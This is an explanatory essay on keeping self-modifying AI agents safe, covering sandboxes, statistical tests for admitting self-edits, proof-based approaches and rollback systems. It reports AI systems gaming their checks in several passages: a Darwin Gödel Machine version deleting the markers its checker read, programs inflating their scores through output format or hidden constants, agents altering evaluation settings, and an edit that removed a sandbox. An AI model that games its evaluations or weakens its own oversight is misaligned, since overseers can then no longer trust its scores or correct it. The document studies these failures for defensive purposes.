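The design is sound but has had little testing. Only one change that the system wrote for itself reached the full set of checks, and the kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost of running the agent. All the published discoveries came from the original genome. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a container or read hidden data, but did not search the logs systematically. By Hossain and Mahmud's standard, this is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether the barriers stopped any attempts or there were none to stop.

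"Fixed" here means that the agent cannot change the kernel while it runs. Ganesan changed the kernel by hand several times to correct faults, and in one operating mode automatic checks replace human approval of new scorers. Claude, the model that powered the agents, also helped write the system's code. A model could therefore influence the fixed part through the code it writes, even if no agent escaped its container, unless someone reviewed that code carefully.

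The scaffolding itself can also contain both fixed and editable parts. Wei and colleagues count sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs among the components of a harness. An agent allowed to edit "its harness" may therefore be allowed to edit its own restraints, unless someone has listed the exceptions. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends that a harness never control its permissions, its grading or its audit logs, and that the logs accept new entries but no changes to old ones.

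### Three jobs for a sandbox

Developers often describe an agent as "sandboxed" without saying what the sandbox is for. It may have to contain a new version of the agent during a trial, contain that version after it passes, or protect the evaluator. A sandbox can do one of these well and fail at the others.

A candidate version is easiest to contain during a trial, because nobody depends on it yet. Engineers can cut off the network, use copies of real data and delete everything afterwards. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small models that write the programs from which their successors develop. Each model runs without network access and cannot start other processes, write outside its own directory or read another model's directory. These restrictions protect the computer. They also protect the experiment, because a successor cannot copy its parent's model file and pass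 as a genuine offspring.

An adopted version needs some of the access that the trial withheld, because it has to do useful work. For example, an agent that maintains a company's server might write a routine for deleting old logs. In the trial the agent deletes only copies, but after adoption it has the password to the real server, and a mistake can delete real records. Operators can still restrict the agent, such as by letting it delete from only one folder, but the restrictions must allow it to do its job.

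The adopted version may also keep changing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's permissions are based on a configuration that may change before its next action. If the server agent installs a software package, it can immediately do anything the package can do, under an approval people gave to the earlier version.

One proposed remedy ties the agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change then cancels the credentials until someone authorises the new configuration. For an agent like Hermes, which reviews its skills after every interaction, this could mean dozens of cancellations a day. Operators could require new authorisation only after significant changes, but they would need a reliable way to recognise these changes, which can be as small as the one-word edit that removed the sandbox in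 STOP.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that sandboxing is also incomplete if the agent still controls how it learns and which edits to itself it accepts. For example, the server agent could rewrite its memory code so that it no longer stores corrections from its operators. This would break no rule about files or networks, but later corrections would have less effect.

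Protecting the evaluator requires a barrier between the agent and its score. If both are in the same sandbox, the agent can give itself full marks without affecting anything outside. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026). The Infinity Machine's separate scoring container guards against such interference, and where a problem has hidden test data, the agent never sees the score that counts.

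A barrier that stops a system from editing its scorer doesn't correct mistakes people made when they wrote it. Two programs got misleading scores from such mistakes without altering their scorers. In STOP, one program scored above 1,000 per cent accuracy by returning its answers in an unexpected format, which made the formula count more correct answers than there were questions. One of the Infinity Machine's tasks was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable values, or parameters. Within two and a half minutes, an agent "reached one parameter" by moving four of the values into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. When Ganesan counted the constants as well, the network had five parameters again.

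## Can tests show that a self-made change is safe to keep?

Even if a system cannot alter its evaluator, a good score may be luck, or the evaluator may measure the wrong thing. The earliest and strictest approach was to require a mathematical proof for each change instead of a score.

### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out how the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself, would find such proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms, statements it takes as given, which describe the hardware, the program's own code, what people know about the environment, and the utility function. It generates pairs, each made of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. When a proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite. The statement it has to prove is:

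utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the program as it is

The right-hand side includes everything the unchanged program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite tomorrow. A proof therefore shows that the machine would not do better by waiting, and it doesn't require exact utilities. If a rewrite takes a second to install and doubles the speed of a subroutine that will run for years, the left-hand side is larger whatever the totals are. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old function. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues would judge a replacement the same way.

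Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement must therefore pass over some real improvements, including any whose proofs take too long to find.

The axioms are a bigger problem in practice. To prove that the tool it wrote for replacing single lines is useful, for example, the bug-fixing agent would have to predict how a language model with billions of weights will handle bugs that nobody has reported yet. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which such a prediction would follow. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also find that the necessary model and proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system. Uncertainty alone is no obstacle, because axioms can include probabilities.

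### Trusting a successor's proofs

A rewrite can also change the part of the program that evaluates proofs, and the new version will then act on proofs that do not exist yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors very like themselves, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove an action safe, and it wants to hand over to a faster successor with the same rule and axioms. To trust the successor in this setting, the agent must prove that the successor's conclusions will be true (LessWrong, *Tiling Agents*). It can't check proofs that the successor hasn't found yet, so it needs a general statement: "if these axioms prove an action safe, the action is safe."

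Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" can already prove S. Let S be the false statement 0 = 1. A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable would be able to prove "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. An agent therefore can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is reliable. It could do so for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a weaker one again, so each generation would lose some reasoning power.

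The obstacle affects agents that require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results showing that agents that maximise expected utility would do so. These agents still need a source for their probabilities, and today's self-editing agents get their evidence from tests.

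### Why a higher score is not enough

The simplest test is to keep a change if the score goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a scientist who tries many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whatever looks significant. Scores on a small set of tasks vary by chance, so a system that tries enough changes will find some that raise the score by luck.

ZayxShawn measured the effect on small language models (0.5 to 3 billion weights) that edited their own prompts for school mathematics problems. Every edit was tested on the same 40 problems. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find among many useless edits. Of the changes that the simple rule adopted, 30 to 42 per cent brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. In other runs, where no large improvement was available, the rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run.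 Of these, 72 to 100 per cent were useless or harmful, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points.

PACE replaces the comparison of scores with a bet. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and only problems that exactly one of them solves count. A stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version wins, and shrinks by half each time the old version wins. The system adopts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but with one loss it takes ten wins.

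If the new version is no better, every bet is at best fair. The expected stake therefore never rises above 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. In the runs with the harmful instruction, PACE adopted only the real improvement. It needed about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the simple rule because it could stop as soon as the evidence was clear.

The one-in-20 limit applies to each candidate separately. A system that tries 80 useless changes could still adopt four of them on average.

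### A limit on error for the whole run

Wei and colleagues give an admission rule that limits the chance of even one bad adoption in an entire run. The derivation is short:

1. Fix the candidate, then draw m fresh tasks and run both versions on them. For each task, subtract the old version's loss from the new version's. Loss runs from 0 for success to 1 for failure, so each difference lies between −1 and 1, and a negative difference is an improvement.
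2. Let Δ̂ be the average difference measured on these tasks and Δ the true average over all tasks of this type. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers, the chance that Δ exceeds Δ̂ by t or more is at most e^(−mt²/2).
3. A run of T rounds with K candidates in each makes KT comparisons. To keep the total chance of error at or below δ, allow each comparison a chance of δ/(KT).
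4. Set e^(−mt²/2) equal to δ/(KT) and solve for t.

The system adopts a change only if the result is still an improvement after adding this margin of error:

Δ̂ + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m) < 0

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations, so T = 80. Assume one candidate per round (K = 1) and a 5 per cent chance of error (δ = 0.05). KT/δ is 1,600, and its natural logarithm is 7.38. With 60 fresh tasks, the margin is √(14.76/60) = 0.496. A new version would have to gain about 50 percentage points to qualify, for example by solving 70 per cent of tasks instead of 20 per cent.

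Certifying a measured gain of 5 points takes about 5,900 fresh tasks in every round. Even with that many tasks, a change with a true gain of 5 points will measure below 5 about half the time, and the system will reject it. Accepting such a change nine times out of ten takes about 14,300 tasks, by a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a similar test.

Running both versions on 5,900 tasks would cost about $69,000 a round, or $5.5 million for 80 rounds, at the price per SWE-bench task in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. That experiment's whole run cost about $22,000.

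Sixty tasks are too few to detect a modest improvement by this method, even if the system makes only one round of changes. With a single change, 60 tasks would still require a gain of 32 points, and certifying a gain of 5 points would still take about 2,400 tasks.

The bound is conservative, though, because it allows for the two versions giving opposite results on every task, when in practice they usually agree on most. Wu and colleagues also describe an exact test that counts only the disagreements. Suppose that, on 60 tasks, the new version solves 11 that the old one failed and fails none that the old one solved. If the versions were equally good, the chance of this would be one in 2,048, the same as 11 heads in a row. The threshold for the 80-round run is one in 1,600, so the change passes with a gain of 18 points instead of the 50 that the bound requires.

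The Darwin Gödel Machine claims no certificate of either kind. A certificate is hardly necessary during the search, because the system keeps low-scoring versions as possible parents, and a lucky score wastes little more than some computing. The evidence matters more when people choose a version to use. The best agent gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the researchers used to compare versions, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. Selection on a small set of tasks would produce a gap like this, though the remaining tasks may also have been harder to improve on.

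An open-ended system has no T to put into the formula, but it can still limit its total error. One schedule that Wu and colleagues suggest gives test number k an error allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)). These allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the system runs. They do shrink, so each new change needs stronger evidence than the last. With δ at 5 per cent, the first test is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of error, and the tenth only 0.045 per cent.

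### Good changes that fail the test

The number of good changes a rule rejects also matters, because a rule that rejects everything never lets a bad change through. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Their rule treats the tasks an agent used to fail separately from those it used to solve. Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks. A change fixes some of these failures, which adds 9 points to the agent's overall score, and shifts its results on the other 60 per cent by at most 10 points on average. In the worst case, the whole shift is a loss, which lowers the overall score by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points and leaves a guaranteed gain of 3.

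The researchers had an agent propose 288 changes to its own scaffolding for data-science programming and tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings. Two changes passed the rule for adoption. The researchers then ran every valid candidate again on separate tasks, three times each. Between 26 and 39 per cent of the candidates met the target, depending on how the agent had produced them. Both adopted changes met it, as did dozens that had failed the rule.

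One rejected change shows how this happened. It had to add at least 5 points on previously failed tasks, and its measured contribution was 14.6. But with so few tasks, the true figure could have been as low as 3.8, so the change failed the test. Later runs put the contribution at 5.5 points or more, which showed that the change was good and that the original test had produced too little evidence.

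The problem gets worse as an agent improves because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the minimum number of test runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining distance to a perfect score, so halving u doubles this lower bound.

The amount of evidence to demand therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Rejecting dozens of good changes to avoid one bad one might be worthwhile for the program that controls a company's payments, but it would not be for a personal assistant's formatting preferences.

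### Small losses add up

Testers often settle for showing that a change does no noticeable harm, but Wei and colleagues show that small permitted losses accumulate. A half-point drop in performance on older tasks may look acceptable, and a 60-task test could not detect it, because each task counts for 1.7 points. Over eighty rounds, such drops could add up to 40 points. An agent that once fixed 70 per cent of database bugs could end up fixing 30 per cent, even though every version passed a comparison with the one before.

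A series of updates can leave a system performing far worse than the original, even if each update was judged not much worse than the last. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work on medical prediction software, where researchers call this "bio-creep".

One version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may accept any rewrite that is provably no worse than the current version. This is harmless because a series of such rewrites can't leave the system worse than the original. If a test instead accepts rewrites that are at most half a point worse, the losses can add up. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor would catch this decline, provided someone kept the original and enough fresh tasks of the older types.

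An average can hide losses too. If database bugs are a tenth of the tasks, the agent can lose 40 points on them and gain 5 on everything else, and its average will still rise by half a point. Given enough tasks, the admission rule would correctly certify that change, because it guarantees only that the average has improved.

### Why the tasks have to be fresh

The derivation assumed that the candidate was final before anyone drew the test tasks, so the inequality no longer applies if the system has already seen results on those tasks. In the extreme case, an agent stores the answers to 60 tasks and scores 100 per cent without improving at anything else.

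A milder form of this can happen without cheating. If a change has no real value but happens to alter the results on six of the tasks, each as likely to get better as worse, it will raise the score about 34 per cent of the time. If the system keeps only the changes that raise its score, its score on those tasks will gradually rise while its ability stays the same.

Each time the system learns whether a change passed, it learns something about the tasks, and its next proposal may depend on that. Keeping the answers secret does not solve this problem, and neither does correcting for the number of comparisons, as Wei and colleagues point out. The Darwin Gödel Machine also showed hidden tests to the model that diagnosed its mistakes, so later good scores on the same tasks are weaker evidence.

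### Reusing tests by limiting what the system can become

One way to reuse test tasks safely is for people to restrict the system's possible versions in advance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) bases this method on a measure of capacity called the VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples for which a learner can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no answers.

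They illustrate this with a learner that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two groups. With a polynomial of degree d, it can sort d + 1 points in any way. Suppose it has 100 training examples and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, so each change looks like an improvement. By degree 99 it can fit the examples perfectly even if the answers are random, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that it will sort the next point correctly.

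Their first theorem turns this into a general limit. A learner can be sure of learning from a finite number of examples, wherever the data come from, only if the set of all versions it could become has limited capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A program with one fixed table of answers has zero capacity, but the set of all such programs has unlimited capacity, and a system that can rewrite its table can become any of them.

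Wang and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two gates:

- **Validation:** the measured error must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which the test could misjudge any permitted version. It counts twice because the old version may look worse than it is and the new one better. τ is the improvement that people want guaranteed.
- **Capacity:** the new version must belong to a collection with limited capacity, which people fixed before looking at the validation data.

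With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, so the changes must eventually stop. If the error starts at 40 per cent, the best permitted version has an error of 10 per cent, and τ is 1 percentage point, the system can make at most 30 changes. A system under this rule is limited in what it can become and how many changes it can make, so its self-modification is no longer fully open-ended.

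In return, the same validation tasks can serve for every round, because ε covers all the permitted versions at once. The cost depends on how many versions there are. For a finite number N, a standard formula gives ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of validation tasks. Suppose 2ε should be 5 points and δ is again 5 per cent:

| What the system may change | Permitted versions | Tasks needed |
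|---|---|---|
| Ten timeouts, each from 30 to 60 seconds | 820 trillion | about 30,000, reusable |
| Any 1,000 characters of its own code | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | about 4.4 million, reusable |
| Anything, with fresh tasks for each of 80 rounds | no limit | about 470,000 in total |

Testing every change takes much less work in ordinary tuning when the settings come from a fixed list. An agent that writes code could produce so many different programs that using fresh tasks to test its changes takes less work than testing every possible program, even though each task can be used only once.

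These are worst-case figures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better on new data than such bounds predict, so a system that exceeds the capacity limit may still work well, but without a guarantee. The rule also fails if the system can loosen its own gates, and Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved the problem of protecting those gates.

### When the score rises for the wrong reason

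All of these calculations concern the score. Wei and colleagues add a term to the admission rule for cases where the score itself can be wrong. If η is the largest difference between a version's measured loss and what people actually care about, the margin grows by 2η. For example, if each version's score may be off by 3 points, the new version must gain an additional 6 points. Adding tasks reduces the statistical margin but not η.

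An experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* shows how large η can become. Language models sometimes write as though they had used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they had not. The researchers asked the system to reduce this. To detect it, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it used a tool. A checker then looked for these markers in the text the model had written itself. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool's output instead of running the tool.

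One version removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. With none for the agent to imitate, the checker detected nothing wrong, and the agent scored highly without solving the problem. Another line of versions first improved the logs so that they revealed more of the false reports, and one version in that line scored 1.67 without evading the checker.

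This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A statistical certificate would not have helped, because the score did not rise by chance. On 5,900 new tasks, the checker would still have found nothing, and the certificate's statistical confidence would have increased.

The researchers hid the checking code while the agents edited themselves, and found that gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible. Hiding a checker therefore helps, but an agent may still alter the evidence the checker reads. Here, the checker depended on logs that were part of the agent's editable code. Producing the logs outside the agent would have blocked this trick.

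Cheating on tests is also common among AI models that don't edit themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model cheats in this sense when it appears to complete a difficult task but has exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings.

Even a low rate of cheating would matter in a long run. If each of 80 rounds has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a candidate that cheats, the chance of at least one such candidate is 55 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance per round, it is 98 per cent. Selection makes the problem worse, as it did in STOP, because successful cheating raises a candidate's score.

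### What proof can do now

Proofs have become much easier to obtain since Schmidhuber's paper. For a long time, only a few programs were worth the effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the major early successes. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions, and its makers proved in 2005 that its translations are correct. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

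AI models now write machine-checked proofs, in which a small, trusted program verifies every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the model Claude produced a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. Such checkers work for software as well as mathematics. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* notes that the checker Rocq was used to verify both the CompCert compiler and a proof of the four-colour theorem.

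People can rely on a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it, which makes proofs attractive for self-modifying systems. When an agent rewrites the function for database timeouts, no number of tests can show that the function will never return 45,000 seconds, because some untested combination of query size and load might produce that result, whereas a proof can cover every combination. If the admission test requires a proof that the result always lies between 30 and 60 seconds, people again know something in advance about every change that passes, as they did with the autonomic manager, even though the agent may write the function in any way that meets this limit.

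The proof covers only the property it states. It does not show that 45 seconds is a sensible wait for a large query, or that the function never deletes a log file, unless someone included that too. Similarly, a proof that a program can never crash with a memory error does not show that its results are correct. The agent also needs a new proof whenever it changes the code.

Faster proof-writing therefore removes only one of the Gödel machine's difficulties. The machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful, and nobody can yet state that as a theorem for a learning system. A programmer can write down exactly what it means for fixed code never to spend more than $10. But whether an assistant gives better advice than the last one depends on what counts as better and on how a trained model will answer questions that nobody knows yet, so the evidence has to come from tests and people's judgement.

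Some designs combine proofs for the fixed code with tests for the learned part. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes an agent program in which each new feature must pass tests that people wrote before the feature existed. The central safety rule is that every action needs a single-use permit from a control program. Soni wrote a simplified model of this mechanism and ran a checker through all 291 of its possible states, which found none that broke the rule.

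A checker with a bug might approve anything, so Soni also tested the checker on models with deliberate faults. The checker found a way around the permit in the faulty model in four steps. A similar check covered the 72 possible situations in which the system decides whether to adopt a change to itself. One rule there is that the decision must rest on verified answers, never on the model's own confidence.

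In a trial with a small language model, this gate adopted a strategy that raised accuracy from 20 to 70 per cent. It rejected one candidate that had only made the model more confident and another that had made it less accurate. The trial was run only once. Soni built the system alone and also wrote all of its tests, and calls this self-grading the fundamental limitation of such safety claims.

The exhaustive checks cover only the simplified model, and the real program could still differ from it. To look for differences, Soni replayed a million artificial records of permitted behaviour through the model, which accepted them all. The model also leaves out the learned component that scores how risky each action is. The check can therefore show that no action in the model happens without a permit, but not that the system grants permits only to safe actions.

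## What can rollback undo?

Some bad changes pass every test, so a system that modifies itself also needs a way to undo changes. The accounting system that Kephart and Chess imagined could revert a faulty upgrade within minutes, before much depended on it. Reverting a change is harder after days of use, because by then the system has done other work that people want to keep, and some of its results have reached people outside it.

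### A mail server with an undo function

For *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an e-mail server that its operators could return to an earlier state. They cited estimates that operators' mistakes cause roughly 20 to 50 per cent of system outages. An operator could usually restore a backup, but this lost everything that had happened since the backup was made.

Suppose an operator installs a spam filter in the morning and discovers in the afternoon that it has been deleting legitimate mail. The system corrects this in three steps:

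1. Rewind: it restores all the server's stored data, including the operating system and the mail software, to a point before the filter.
2. Repair: the operator corrects the filter or makes any other change.
3. Replay: it repeats everything that users and senders asked the server to do since that point, and the corrected filter now handles the mail.

Replay depends on what the system has recorded. A separate program sat between the users and the server and logged each request before the server processed it. It recorded what the user asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting changes to files. Replaying a log of file changes would have copied the filter's mistakes back over the repair.

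The logged requests also had to make sense on the repaired server. Mail programs can refer to messages by position, so "delete message 5" might delete a different message after the repair restores lost mail. Brown and Patterson therefore gave every message a permanent identifier.

After a replay, a mailbox may no longer match what its owner remembers. For example, the corrected filter may remove a message the user has already read. The system kept a short digital fingerprint of what it had shown each user and compared the fingerprint with the output of the replay. If a message the user had seen was missing or different, the system left an explanation in the mailbox. It ignored messages that appeared for the first time, since recovering them was the purpose of the repair.

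Users may also have acted on what they saw. If someone had deleted a message after reading it and the replay changed that message, the system cancelled the deletion and let the user decide again. If someone had tried and failed to create a folder with an illegal name, the replay did not try again, even if the repaired server would now accept the name. The user had probably chosen another name by then.

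Rejected mail was the hardest case because the sender was outside the system. Once a sender had received a final rejection, the system would not deliver the message on replay, because it could not detect what the sender had done in response. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final rejection, typically by four hours, and immediately sent a notice that delivery had failed but the server would keep trying. An operator who found the mistake during the delay could still get the mail delivered.

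The researchers measured the undo system's overhead with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. The system added 62 milliseconds to an empty delivery session and 484 milliseconds to the median session in which a user read mail. Its log grew by about 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, so one 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of requests from all 10,000. Rewinding took 8 seconds, or nearly ten minutes if the operator wanted the option to cancel it later.

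Replay was slower, taking about 23 minutes for half an hour of peak traffic. At that rate, a full day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours. During replay, new mail had to wait, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human participants and found that it made the service more dependable, although some of the tool's behaviour needed improvement.

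Brown and Patterson did not try to recall mail that users had already sent across the internet.

### Saving what an edit destroys

The autonomic manager in the timeout example could reverse its change by replacing 60 with 30, because its designers knew the earlier value. An AI agent that writes its own edits may run them in situations it didn't foresee. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change to explain why this makes undoing difficult. Once the agent has set the timeout to 60 seconds, the settings file contains only the new value. The earlier value may have been 30 or 45, or the setting may not have existed. An undo that always writes 30 is correct only if the earlier value was 30.

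Before the edit, the agent must therefore record whether the setting exists and, if so, its value. To undo the edit, it restores the old value, or deletes the setting if it didn't exist before.

Edits to an ordered chain are harder to undo. Many servers pass each request through a series of filters, for example one that checks the user's login and then one that records the request. Suppose an agent adds a rate limiter, which refuses requests from anyone who sends too many, to the front of the chain. An undo that deletes the first filter works until someone puts a virus scanner ahead of the limiter, and then it deletes the scanner. Deleting the limiter by name is safer, but if the edit instead moved an existing limiter from third place to the front, the deletion leaves the server without one. A reliable undo needs a record of which filters were there and in what order, and an operation that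 puts a filter back in a particular position.

In EvoUndo, every edit comes with a program that saves information beforehand and another that uses it to undo the edit. Write s for the state before the edit, m for the edit, w for the saving program and u for the undo. The undo is correct if:

u(m(s), w(s)) ≈ s

The sign ≈ means that the two states match in everything that matters, ignoring details such as when a file was saved. Some edits create something, such as a network connection, whose identifier doesn't exist until the edit runs. For these edits, u also receives a record that the edit produces.

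An undo that works once may still fail from another starting point, so the researchers tested each one from 50 different states. It had to work in all ten states that the model could receive detailed feedback on, at least 19 of 20 similar hidden states, and at least 19 of 20 stranger ones, which had features such as unfamiliar settings or extra filters at the front of the chain.

### Improvements with no way back

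Sah and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b write one edit for each of 600 tasks. 281 edits achieved the improvement the task asked for and passed the undo test, 197 achieved it but failed the undo test, and 122 did not achieve it. So 41 per cent of the edits that achieved the improvement could not be reliably undone.

The results depended heavily on which part of the agent the edit changed. Each row covers 100 tasks:

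| What the edit changed | Passed | No improvement | Improved, but undo failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Tools | 38 | 15 | 47 |
| Filter chains | 1 | 24 | 75 |
| Listeners (code that reacts to events) | 91 | 0 | 9 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 39 | 35 |
| Several of these at once | 29 | 40 | 31 |

Settings were never a problem, and filter chains almost always were.

The researchers then left the 197 edits unchanged and gave the model up to four attempts to correct each undo. They tried four kinds of feedback, from a general report of failure to specific hints, and none rescued any of the edits. Starting afresh on each attempt rescued six. The same kinds of feedback had fixed 84 to 98 per cent of 120 cases in which the researchers had deliberately broken a working undo, so planted faults were a poor guide to how well the model could correct its own mistakes.

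Most of the failures came from limits in the language the model had to use to write its undo. The language had operations for settings, prompts, tools and routing (the choice of which model handles a request), but none for putting a filter back in its place. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers wrote a solver, a conventional program with no language model, that split each edit into steps and undid them in reverse order. The solver recovered 48 of the 197 edits in the original language and 191 in a richer one with operations for filter chains, listeners, files and connections. The last six failed because of shortcomings in the solver, such as confusing a tool's identifier with the name it was registered under, so they may be recoverable too.

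The model also did much better with the richer language, rescuing 180 of the 197 edits and bringing the total that passed to 461 of 600. In the original language, it rescued 38 of the 48 recoverable edits once the feedback gave the exact location of each discrepancy. With both the exact feedback and the richer language, it rescued 167, fewer than with the richer language alone, but this drop did not recur in a smaller experiment with another model.

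Better prompting could not make up for a missing operation. People had to supply the means of reversal in advance, as they do with an autonomic manager's effectors. Someone who gives an agent a new kind of thing to edit also has to give it a way to restore that thing.

An undo could pass the test and still fail later. On 300 new tasks, the researchers compared a test that used two visible starting states with one that used 20. With two, 16.8 per cent of the undos that passed later failed in hidden states. With 20, none did, but the share of edits rescued fell from 50 to 35 per cent, and some of the rejected undos were good. For edits to listeners, the stricter test passed none of 50, although 32 met the standard in the hidden states.

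### Keeping the good changes made since

A simpler method would be to copy the agent's state before each edit and restore the copy if necessary. Sah and colleagues compared this with their own method on 300 tasks. In each task, the agent made an edit, a legitimate change followed, and the system had to undo only the edit.

| Method | Second change was in a different part | Second change was in the same part |
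|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the edit touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the undo that the model wrote | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring everything always failed because it also erased the second change. Restoring only what the edit had touched worked best, and the model's undo never succeeded where this method failed. Sah and colleagues designed EvoUndo for things a system can't simply copy and put back, but they have not yet shown that it does better in those cases.

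When both changes affected the same part, for example by each adding a filter to the same chain, even the best method failed almost half the time. None of these tests covered the harder case, in which the second change relies on the first.

The test used a simulated agent whose settings, tools, files and connections formed one structured record. The simulation did not include other companies' services or programs that the agent did not manage. The test compared only the final record with the original, so it would not have detected an undo that restored the record correctly but e-mailed a customer in the process.

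### Keeping the whole history

A system can also keep a complete log of its history, from which people can rebuild any earlier state. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) describes ActiveGraph, a program that records everything an agent does, including changes to the agent's own rules, in a log that accepts additions but no alterations. The program works out the agent's current state by going through the log from the beginning.

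A language model may answer the same question differently each time, which would make an exact replay impossible. ActiveGraph therefore stores the model's answers in the log and reuses them. People can then reconstruct the agent as it was before a particular self-edit, or start a second branch from that point without the edit. If they branch a 200-step run at step 150, the first 149 steps need no new calls to the model.

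Every entry can also link to the earlier entry that triggered it. If the system's operators find a bad rule, they can follow these links to the notes and files it led to. They could not do this with a folder of saved copies.

Nakajima presents this as a possible foundation for self-improving agents but has not tested it on one. Replaying the log gets slower as it grows. Changing the log later also does not undo what a tool has already changed outside the agent. Branching adds another risk because tools run for real again from the branching point onwards. An agent that sent 40 invoices in the original run could send another 40 in the new one unless someone disconnects the tool first.

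### Repairs that may not make things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses rollback to let language models repair cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third plans and runs the repair, and a fourth reverses the repair if necessary. STRATUS changes the services, not its own code, but it raises the same concern as a self-edit because a model writes commands that nobody has reviewed and runs them on a system that people depend on.

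To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS gives each state a severity:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state before each repair, then compares the severity after the repair with the severity before it. The repair stays unless severity has increased, in which case the fourth agent restores the recorded state.

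With all three weights at 1, a service with nine alerts, four broken guarantees and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 15. In one of the paper's examples, the severity is 15 when a repair begins. The repair stops the service, installs a bad update and restarts it. The severity rises to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair, which brings the severity back to 15.

From this rule, Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its level when the failure was first detected. A repair that stays leaves the severity the same or lower, and one that STRATUS undoes leaves it unchanged, so no sequence of the two can raise it. The rule tolerates no loss at all, so small losses cannot add up. The proof relies on three assumptions:

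1. Only one agent changes the service at a time.
2. Undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly.
3. No repair has more than 20 commands.

STRATUS enforces the first assumption by making its agents take turns. Turn-taking would not stop an engineer or another automated program from changing the service during a repair. The Amazon outage began when two programs changed the same records.

To meet the second assumption, STRATUS allows only commands it can reverse. It turns some destructive commands into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup disk when an agent tries to delete it. It keeps its changes in a stack and reverses the most recent first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is not practical for every change, particularly when a service interacts with something outside it.

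The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a repair. Customers would have been using the service while its severity was 24 and then 30. The rule permits a complete outage halfway through, as long as the undo works afterwards. Severity also covers only three measurements, so a repair that corrupted customers' orders without affecting those measurements could pass.

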